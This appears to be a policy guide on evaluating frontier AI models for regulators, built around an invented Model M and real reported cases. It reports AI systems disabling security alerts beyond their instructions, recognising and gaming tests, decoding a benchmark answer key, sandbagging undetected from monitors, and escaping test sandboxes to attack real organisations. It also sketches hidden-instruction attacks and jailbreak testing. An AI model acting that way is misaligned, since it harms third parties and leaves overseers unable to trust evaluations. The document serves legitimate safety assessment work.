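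Signatories must also provide an updated report at least every six months for models that are among their most capable on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. Monitoring after release may also lead to updates.

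### Approving changes in advance

Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a **predetermined change control plan** in its application to sell a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

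A manufacturer of software that finds fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it missed no more fractures than the old one. The FDA would know what the software is for, what could go wrong and which test would detect the problem.

For a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to know the same things about a much wider range of uses. She would need evidence that a given kind of fine-tuning has predictable effects, even on subjects far from the training data, and tests that reliably detect harmful changes, with pass marks that correspond to a real level of risk. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that neither the evidence nor the tests exist yet for fine-tuning in general.

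Plans could work sooner for changes that don't alter the model's weights, such as replacing a filter with one that must block at least as many attacks. The Code already has a modest version of this, requiring developers to set trigger points in their Safety and Security Framework, such as a given amount of further training, at which they run lighter tests. But the AI Office does not approve changes in advance, so passing those tests does not excuse a developer from Measure 7.6.

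### Model M at 94

In this invented example, M's developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 troubleshooting records from partner laboratories and plans to sell the result, version 1.1, as a laboratory assistant. With safeguards off and the settings that gave M its score of 90, version 1.1 gets 94 of the same 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 97%.

Version 1.1 correctly answered six questions that version 1.0 missed, and missed two that version 1.0 answered correctly. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the test does not establish that M has improved. It also cannot rule out a large improvement, because version 1.0 missed only ten questions, which left little room for a higher score. The laboratory records may also contain some of the answers. The developer should check the records for overlap with the test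 and write harder questions.

The first submission is not valid for version 1.1. The case for releasing M depended on its safeguards, which the developer tested on version 1.0, and fine-tuning may have weakened them. The product also has a new use, and the developer cannot show that the model's capability has stayed within a negligible margin. Before selling version 1.1, the developer therefore has to complete a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report, with new tests of refusals that include prompts resembling the laboratory records.

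Whether the first submission still stands for version 1.0 depends on who can fine-tune the model. If only the developer can, the submission stands, because an attacker who buys access to version 1.0 cannot turn it into version 1.1. If customers can fine-tune version 1.0, or its weights are public, the 94 shows what an attacker could get from the model already on sale. The developer would then have to update the report even if it never released version 1.1. It could restrict customers' fine-tuning, but it could not withdraw weights that were already public.

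## Results that change between the test and actual use

Even if Model M's developer never changes version 1.0, customers will use it in ways the test did not cover. They will write in other languages, connect M to their own software and keep conversations going for hours. The test's results may not hold under those conditions.

### What a test of the model leaves out

The same weakness can do different damage in different products, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, or a refund policy if it is used in a customer-service chatbot. An agent with access to payments may send the wrong refund or falsely claim to have sent one.

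Suppose a firm builds a laboratory assistant on M for hospitals in Spain. Like M, the firm is invented.

| Condition | M in the 100-question test | M in the hospital assistant | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None, or a search tool for papers | Search, hospital records and a camera | M sees details that nobody has put into words |
| Permissions | M can only answer | M can order supplies and book equipment | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action |
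| Users | Biologists wrote the questions | Technicians and trainees | Questions are vaguer and omit details |
| Language | English | Mostly Spanish | Accuracy and refusals may both differ |
| Safeguards | Off | The developer's filters and the firm's own instructions | M refuses more, including harmless requests |
| Length of operation | One answer | Sessions of several hours, with memory of earlier ones | Early mistakes affect later work |

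A model's permissions can matter as much as its knowledge. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought the instruction covered the alerts. A question-and-answer test would not have revealed that problem.

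Small errors also add up over a long task. If M gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

The Singapore institute recommends that evaluators access the system the way its users do, with the same filters, memory and tools, but keep the test isolated from live systems. They should score how an agent worked as well as its final result, and compare what it did with what it claims to have done. If the task has a fixed procedure, they can check each step in order. Otherwise they should check the outcome, such as whether the agent updated the right file, because there may be several good ways to do the task.

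These tests have no universal pass mark. The institute suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur and, for everything else, comparing the system with its earlier versions or with people. It acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare.

### Which results another firm can reuse

Companies that build on other developers' models have found general benchmarks of limited use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check public-facing products for harmful content, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). They mostly used test data specific to the product, and many added simulated attacks or unusual cases.

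The AI Act requires M's developer to give firms that build on M enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The hospital firm could divide the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Can the firm reuse the developer's result? |
|---|---|
| M's knowledge without safeguards | Yes, as background, if the firm uses the same version |
| M's resistance to attack | Only if the firm keeps the same filters and adds no new way in |
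| Accuracy on Spanish questions from technicians | No |
| Errors in orders and bookings | No |
| Leaks from hospital records | No |
| Whether staff notice M's mistakes | No |

The second row is easy to get wrong. If the assistant reads documents from outside the hospital, an attacker could hide instructions in one of them. The developer may never have tested its filters against that attack, so the firm would have to.

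### Results with and without safeguards

M's developer now tests the released version with its safeguards on, keeping all other settings the same as in the test where M scored 83. M scores 31, with 31 questions answered correctly, five answered incorrectly and 64 refused. The grader counts refusals as wrong.

The score of 31 is a poor measure of M's knowledge. M answered 36 questions and got 86% of them right, close to its score without safeguards. Even the 86% is a rough measure, because the questions the safeguards blocked may have been harder or easier than those they let through.

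The score of 31 also doesn't prove that the safeguards resist attack, because the evaluators asked each question once, in plain words. If skilled testers could get M to answer 40 of the 64 questions it refused, and 86% of those answers were right, its score would rise to about 65.

| Test of M | Result | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 83, or 90 with more elicitation | How much M knows about troubleshooting |
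| Safeguards on, plain questions | 31 right, five wrong, 64 refused | What an ordinary user gets |
| Safeguards on, skilled attackers | Still to be measured | What a determined attacker can get |

The third result matters most to M's case for release, which depends on its safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3 of the European Commission's Code, developers must test safeguards more thoroughly the more they rely on them to judge the risk acceptable. The second result matters more to the hospital firm, which may find that M refuses too many legitimate questions to be useful.

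"Without safeguards" can also mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. A submission should specify which layers the evaluators removed, since safety training can cause refusals even with the filters off.

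### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call **evaluation awareness**. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tracked a model through an experimental training run meant to improve its capabilities. The share of test runs in which the model mentioned the test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that by March 2026, evaluation awareness had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.

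Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the ability directly. They gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each to find out which kind it was. Each transcript's score, *s*, was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}}),$$

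which is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

Such measurements have their own biases. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most genuine. The questions that worked best for one model could also work badly for another.

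In June 2026, the research lab Neo Research reported that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also showed awareness of being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose in Chinese models from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

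A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Developers therefore also count how often models mention being tested without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate of such mentions than in earlier models. This rate is only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

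Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internal state. In November 2026 it reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed, or whether it improved or worsened. Without such an estimate, a regulator can't tell how much to discount a good result.

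### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some evidence suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. According to another passage, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the new rate is above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also offered a less worrying explanation, which is that Opus 4.6 might assess whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse, and it would do the same with real users.

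Claude Fable 5.2 showed a larger effect in a small experiment. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

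OpenAI has evidence that models can also do worse in a test than in actual use. Infobae reports a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases in records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

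The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because in that case they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

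*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that another study found reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. The effect appears to depend on the model and the test, so a regulator cannot apply the same correction to every result.

A reviewer can calculate how much a reassuring result depends on the runs where the model recognised the test. Suppose M works as an agent in 1,000 test runs and never misbehaves. If all the runs resemble real use, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%. If M recognised the test in 400 runs, and those runs provide no evidence about real use, the other 600 give a bound of 0.5%. If M recognised the test in 950 runs, only 50 are left and the bound is about 6%. This calculation assumes that the developer can tell which runs M recognised as tests, and that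 the remaining runs are otherwise typical.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might hide what it can do in a capability test, which researchers call **sandbagging**. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, treats this as a possibility. A model could do so to improve its chances of release, to reduce the monitoring it faces, or because people instructed it to.

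Sandbagging would matter most if M had scored, say, 60 and the developer had called it safe. To test for it, the developer could fine-tune M on correct answers to practice questions. A sudden jump in M's score after very little training would suggest M had already known the answers, although a small gain would not rule out sandbagging.

A model can also score higher because it recognises a test. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-research benchmark, found its encrypted answer key and decoded it.

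### What to disclose about test recognition

The Code lists a model's ability to know whether it is in an evaluation among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also counts detecting an evaluation and underperforming as a form of deception. M's developer should therefore report, for each evaluation that supports its case:

- how often M mentioned the test, and how the developer looked for such mentions;
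- how M behaved with and without them, and what it thought the test measured;
- what happened when the developer made the test more realistic, or told M outright that it was a test;
- how M behaves in comparable records of real use, if any exist;
- whether training discouraged M from mentioning tests, which would make a low rate less informative;
- whether any outside evaluator declined to reach a conclusion, and why.

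*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned the test too often for the results to be reliable. A submission that listed only completed assessments would have left out the evaluator's decision.

Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, it also relied for that model on a pilot among its staff and on test environments it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. But OpenAI warns that even simulations based on real conversations can look artificial if the tools return inconsistent answers, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next. An older model's failure to recognise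 a test is therefore weak evidence that M cannot recognise it.

### Describing the environment as verified

Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure concerns tests in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

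Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April, but Anthropic only began looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test. For about three months, Anthropic could have mistakenly written "no internet access" in a submission in good faith.

The error also affects how a reader should interpret Claude's behaviour:

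- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website address matched the name of the fictional one. It eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
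- An internal research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, which is the opposite of the mistake evaluators usually worry about. When a test prompt says that nothing is real, the result shows how a model acts when it believes that, and may not predict how it acts otherwise. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

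According to Anthropic, better checks of every route to the internet before the tests, live monitoring and closer review of the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A submission should therefore describe what the evaluators checked as well as what they intended. M's developer could include a table like this, again with invented entries:

| Intended condition | Check | Finding |
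|---|---|---|
| M can reach only a database of papers | Staff tried 50 outside addresses before the test and read the network logs afterwards | All 50 attempts failed; the logs show no other connections |
| All filters are off | Staff sent ten requests that the filters normally block | All ten reached M |
| M cannot read the answer key | Staff searched the test machine with M's permissions | They found an old copy and deleted it before the test |
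| M's working stops at 15,000 words | Staff measured the longest answer | 14,200 words |

If an outside company supplies the environment, both parties should sign off on the checks, since each may otherwise assume the other has done them.

### Stating the conditions and monitoring them

Under the Code, developers can demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. M's developer could put this in a short statement:

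*Version 1.0, with safeguards off and a search tool for papers, named the correct cause of 90 out of 100 failed experiments that biologists had described in written English. The result does not cover photographs, other languages, long conversations or versions that customers have fine-tuned.*

The case for release needs a similar statement about M's safeguards, with predictions that monitoring could contradict. Suppose the developer's tests show that M's filters miss 1% of dangerous requests in English and 10% in other languages. The overall rate depends on how people use M:

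$$m = \sum_j w_j m_j,$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the share of dangerous requests in language group *j* and *m<sub>j</sub>* is the share of those that the filters miss. If the developer expects 5% of dangerous requests to be in other languages, the filters should miss about 1.5% overall. If monitoring finds that the true share is 30%, the rate is 3.7%, although neither M nor its filters have changed.

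Measure 3.5 of the Code requires developers to monitor their models after release to check whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Developers who sell products built on their own model must monitor it in those products too. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, watching public forums and known malware, and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning where it is hidden from outsiders.

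Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where available. This does not apply to risks for which the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can look for problems that the developer did not think to monitor.

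A lack of reports is weak evidence that M is safe. Attackers have no reason to report a successful jailbreak, and the developer may not see what happens inside the hospital firm's product unless the firm agrees to share its logs. Victims may not notice an attack. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the attack.

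## Turning results into a risk assessment

Model M's developer now has four results from the same 100 questions: 83 with little elicitation, 90 with more, 94 after fine-tuning and 31 with safeguards on. To turn them into a risk assessment, the developer has to say how harm could occur, how much M would add to the danger, and whether that is acceptable. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories write scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2), model how the harm would happen (Measure 3.3), estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4), and apply acceptance criteria they have already justified (Measure 4.1).

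### The harm scenario

Measure 3.3 calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling but doesn't prescribe a method. One simple method is to break a risk scenario into steps and identify the evidence relevant to each.

| Step in the scenario | Possible evidence | What M's tests add |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with harmful aims gets instructions and materials | Past attacks, intelligence assessments, suppliers' controls | Nothing |
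| An experiment fails, and the person asks M why | How often novices fail at such work | Nothing |
| M's safeguards let the request through | Attacks by skilled testers | The 31, for plain questions only |
| M names the true cause | Troubleshooting tests | The 83, 90 and 94 |
| The person carries out a remedy that works | Laboratory studies with novices | Nothing, since the graders ignored remedies |
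| The product works and causes harm | Expert judgement and history | Nothing |

Three of the four scores concern a single step, troubleshooting, and another 1,000 troubleshooting questions would provide no information about the other steps. To assess those, the developer needs what Measure 3.1 calls model-independent information, such as incident databases, literature reviews, forecasts and expert interviews.

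The scenario also gives M only one role. If M could help plan the work as well, the developer would need a second scenario and a different test.

### Thresholds and safety margins

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define risk tiers for each risk the Code specifies, including chemical and biological risks. The tiers must be measurable, be based at least partly on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. M's threshold of 80 can serve as a tier, but M has passed it, so the developer also needs a higher tier and a harder test. The next tier might be the point at which novices using M complete laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices using only the internet.

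The developer should also explain how it chose the threshold. Suppose it chose 80, a little above the experts' average of 74, because it thought a model with that score could replace the expert a novice lacks. A reviewer could reply that an average expert would already greatly help a novice, so the threshold should have been 74 or lower.

Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin has to allow for later gains in capability, for errors in the assessment such as under-elicitation, and for people getting around the safeguards. M's results give a rough idea of the first two. Better elicitation added seven points and fine-tuning added four. If the developer tests a future model with little elicitation and wants to be fairly sure that nobody could bring it to 80, the model would have to score about 60 or below. A score of 60 out of 100 has a 95% interval that reaches 69%, and the 11 points from elicitation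 and fine-tuning would bring that to 80. Even 60 may be too high a threshold, since a model that starts there has more room to improve than M had at 83.

Safeguards can have a margin too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works to reduce false alarms. The drawback of that margin is that the filters block some of customers' legitimate work.

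### The trial with laboratory novices

It is hard to test whether a correct answer leads to a successful experiment, because the test takes a laboratory, weeks of work and many volunteers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

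Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

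Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial found no significant difference, but this does not rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The team had planned for much higher rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The Code asks developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been when they set a margin, and these forecasts are a reason for caution about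 relying on expert judgement alone.

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. The group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an unplanned Bayesian analysis. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive.

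A developer can conclude from this that mid-2025 models probably did not multiply such novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6, but not that the models made no difference. If the developer had decided beforehand that it could tolerate an uplift of 1.5 times, the trial would not show that their uplift was below that limit.

The trial provides even less evidence about newer models. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, 40% of participants with model access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A model that makes fewer sequence errors, or users with more practice, could remove some of those obstacles. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

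M's developer can cite the trial as a reason not to read 90 correct answers as a 90% chance of success in the lab, since the models in the trial had also done well on written tests. But the trial doesn't establish an upper limit on how much M helps.

### Estimating likelihood and severity

One way to estimate the added risk from M is to multiply along the scenario:

$$\Delta = N\,b\,(q_1 - q_0)\,r$$

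Here *Δ* is the expected number of extra attacks a year, *N* is the number of would-be attackers a year who get stuck on a failed experiment, and *b* is the share of them who get M's help despite its safeguards. The chance of solving the problem is *q*<sub>0</sub> without M and *q*<sub>1</sub> with it, and *r* is the chance that someone who solves it then causes harm.

Suppose *N* is 1, *b* is 20%, *q*<sub>0</sub> is 5% and *r* is 10%. If M multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 7.1% and *Δ* is 0.00042, or one extra attack in about 2,400 years. If M multiplies it by 2.62, the result is one extra attack in about 600 years. Only the two multipliers come from the trial, and using them assumes that M helps no more than the models of mid-2025 did.

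Even a small probability can be unacceptable if the harm is severe. If such an attack killed 10,000 people, one attack every 2,400 years would average about four deaths a year, although almost every year would have none.

Multiplying guesses produces another guess, however precise it looks. The steps may also depend on each other, since a person skilled enough to defeat M's filters may be better than most at laboratory work. But writing the calculation down shows which guess matters most. If *N* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the answer varies a hundredfold, far more than it does between the two multipliers, so the developer would learn more from people who study terrorism than from another benchmark.

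Under Measure 3.4, developers may express risk as a qualitative score such as "moderate", a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges of probability and damage. Using words is more honest when nobody has a good figure for *N*, but readers may interpret "unlikely" differently, so the developer should give the approximate range it means.

### Safety cases

A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. A safety case starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a reader can check. The Code does not mandate this format, but a safety case could supply the justification that Measure 7.2 requires.

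Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its argument about misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, has eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic says only "somewhat unlikely" in two of the four.

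Several weak findings can support a strong conclusion if they don't share a flaw. If four independent findings each cut the odds of a hidden fault to a third, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. But if all four assume that the models don't recognise tests, an error in that assumption could invalidate them all. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A reviewer should therefore check whether each sub-claim would still hold if that were true.

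### Inability and safeguards

Developers have two main ways to argue that a model will not help people cause harm. They can argue that the model lacks the capability, or that it has the capability but safeguards keep attackers from using it.

| | Argument from inability | Argument from safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Even at its best, the model gives too little help to matter | The model could help, but attackers won't get that help |
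| Results it needs | Well-elicited scores with safeguards off; checks for deliberate underperformance; fine-tuned versions, if others can fine-tune; comparisons with people | Repeated attacks by skilled testers; checks on what filters miss; monitoring; protection of the weights against theft |
| What would defeat it | Better elicitation, a new tool or further training | A new jailbreak, stolen weights or access to fine-tuning |
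| M's relevant results | 83, 90 and 94 | 31, with attack tests missing |

Evidence that safeguards work can't fill a gap in the argument that a model is incapable, or vice versa. M's score of 31 mostly reflects refusals, so it doesn't show that M lacks the capability. M's developer can no longer argue inability at the threshold it set, so its whole case depends on safeguards that no skilled attacker has yet tested.

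Safety cases have a poor record when the people writing them start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An AI developer whose earlier models caused no known disaster could make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer and calling them "risk cases". Developers can also have someone outside the product team write the strongest case against release and attach it.

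Critics also point out that an aircraft engineer can calculate how metal fatigues, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model will behave. This is a good reason to distrust a confident AI safety case, but a weaker reason not to write one. Trying to write one may show that the developer cannot support a claim the case depends on, and the developer can then restrict access to the model.

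Omissions are harder to deal with, because a reader can check every claim in the document and still not know which dangers its author failed to imagine. Anthropic's report includes an explicit claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Readers can challenge that claim, but no test can establish it. In July 2026, models broke out of test environments and caused harm during the evaluations themselves, which a scenario about malicious customers would have missed.

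### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons and argues that the model isn't capable enough for new ones. The safeguards are the same expanded set that it applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

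The inability argument is based on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's evaluations, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. According to MCNAIR's outside analysis, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of the evidence on the earlier model came from exercises in which Mythos 5.1 failed to give experts and non-experts strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. These failures are relevant because CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

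The argument is useful because readers learn what the model lacks and so know what to look for in the next one. But the comparison can be no stronger than the judgement on the earlier model, and those judgements had become harder to make. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later system card, Anthropic then reported that little had changed between Mythos 5 and 5.1. Modest differences between successive models can still add up to a crossed threshold. Anthropic could guard against this by also comparing every new model with one fixed reference.

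According to the same commentary, the CB-2 evaluations have shifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. MCNAIR also knows of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. But human exercises are not necessarily worse evidence. The novice trial was one, and it revealed a gap between written tests and laboratory work that no benchmark had measured. It also had a registered plan, a comparison group and blinded assessors. A regulator should ask which of these features Anthropic's exercises had, and what result would have counted as crossing CB-2.

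She should also check that the threshold hasn't changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reports that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording asks whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, which sounds harder to reach. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Either way, a "no" may not mean the same thing under both wordings.

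### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. In the weeks between, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its protections, which gave it more time to prepare than if it had waited for confirmation.

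A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data contained the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it started with an ordinary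 user's rights and gained full control.

OpenAI had the easier claim to prove, because a working attack demonstrates a capability even if the test was imperfect. Anthropic had to interpret failures, which can also come from weak elicitation. OpenAI's finding still goes somewhat beyond its examples, which cover fewer systems than the "many" in its first condition. If OpenAI was wrong, the result was delay and extra restrictions. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-2, it has released a more dangerous model than it realised, although its safeguards may still block some of the harm.

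Once Astra was classified as Critical, its release depended on safeguards against malicious users and against the model's own unauthorised actions. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving 8.5% for other layers to catch. If a filter missed a tenth of those and its errors were unrelated to the model's, 0.85% of all requests would get through, but up to 8.5% could if the same jailbreaks defeated both layers. A safeguards argument therefore needs tests of all the layers together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a useful test of the model layer, in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget.

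To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI recreated the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In the system card, revised on 9 September, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told it to evade detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. This would weaken any argument that Astra lacks a capability because it scored low, but it does not weaken the Critical finding, which is based on high scores.

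OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *Path to Astra* does not say how likely severe harm still is, or what finding would reverse the conclusion. A Model Report under the Code would have to include both.

### A one-page assessment of model M

The assessment below is invented, like the case itself. Its author has only the four results and what earlier tests showed about their limits.

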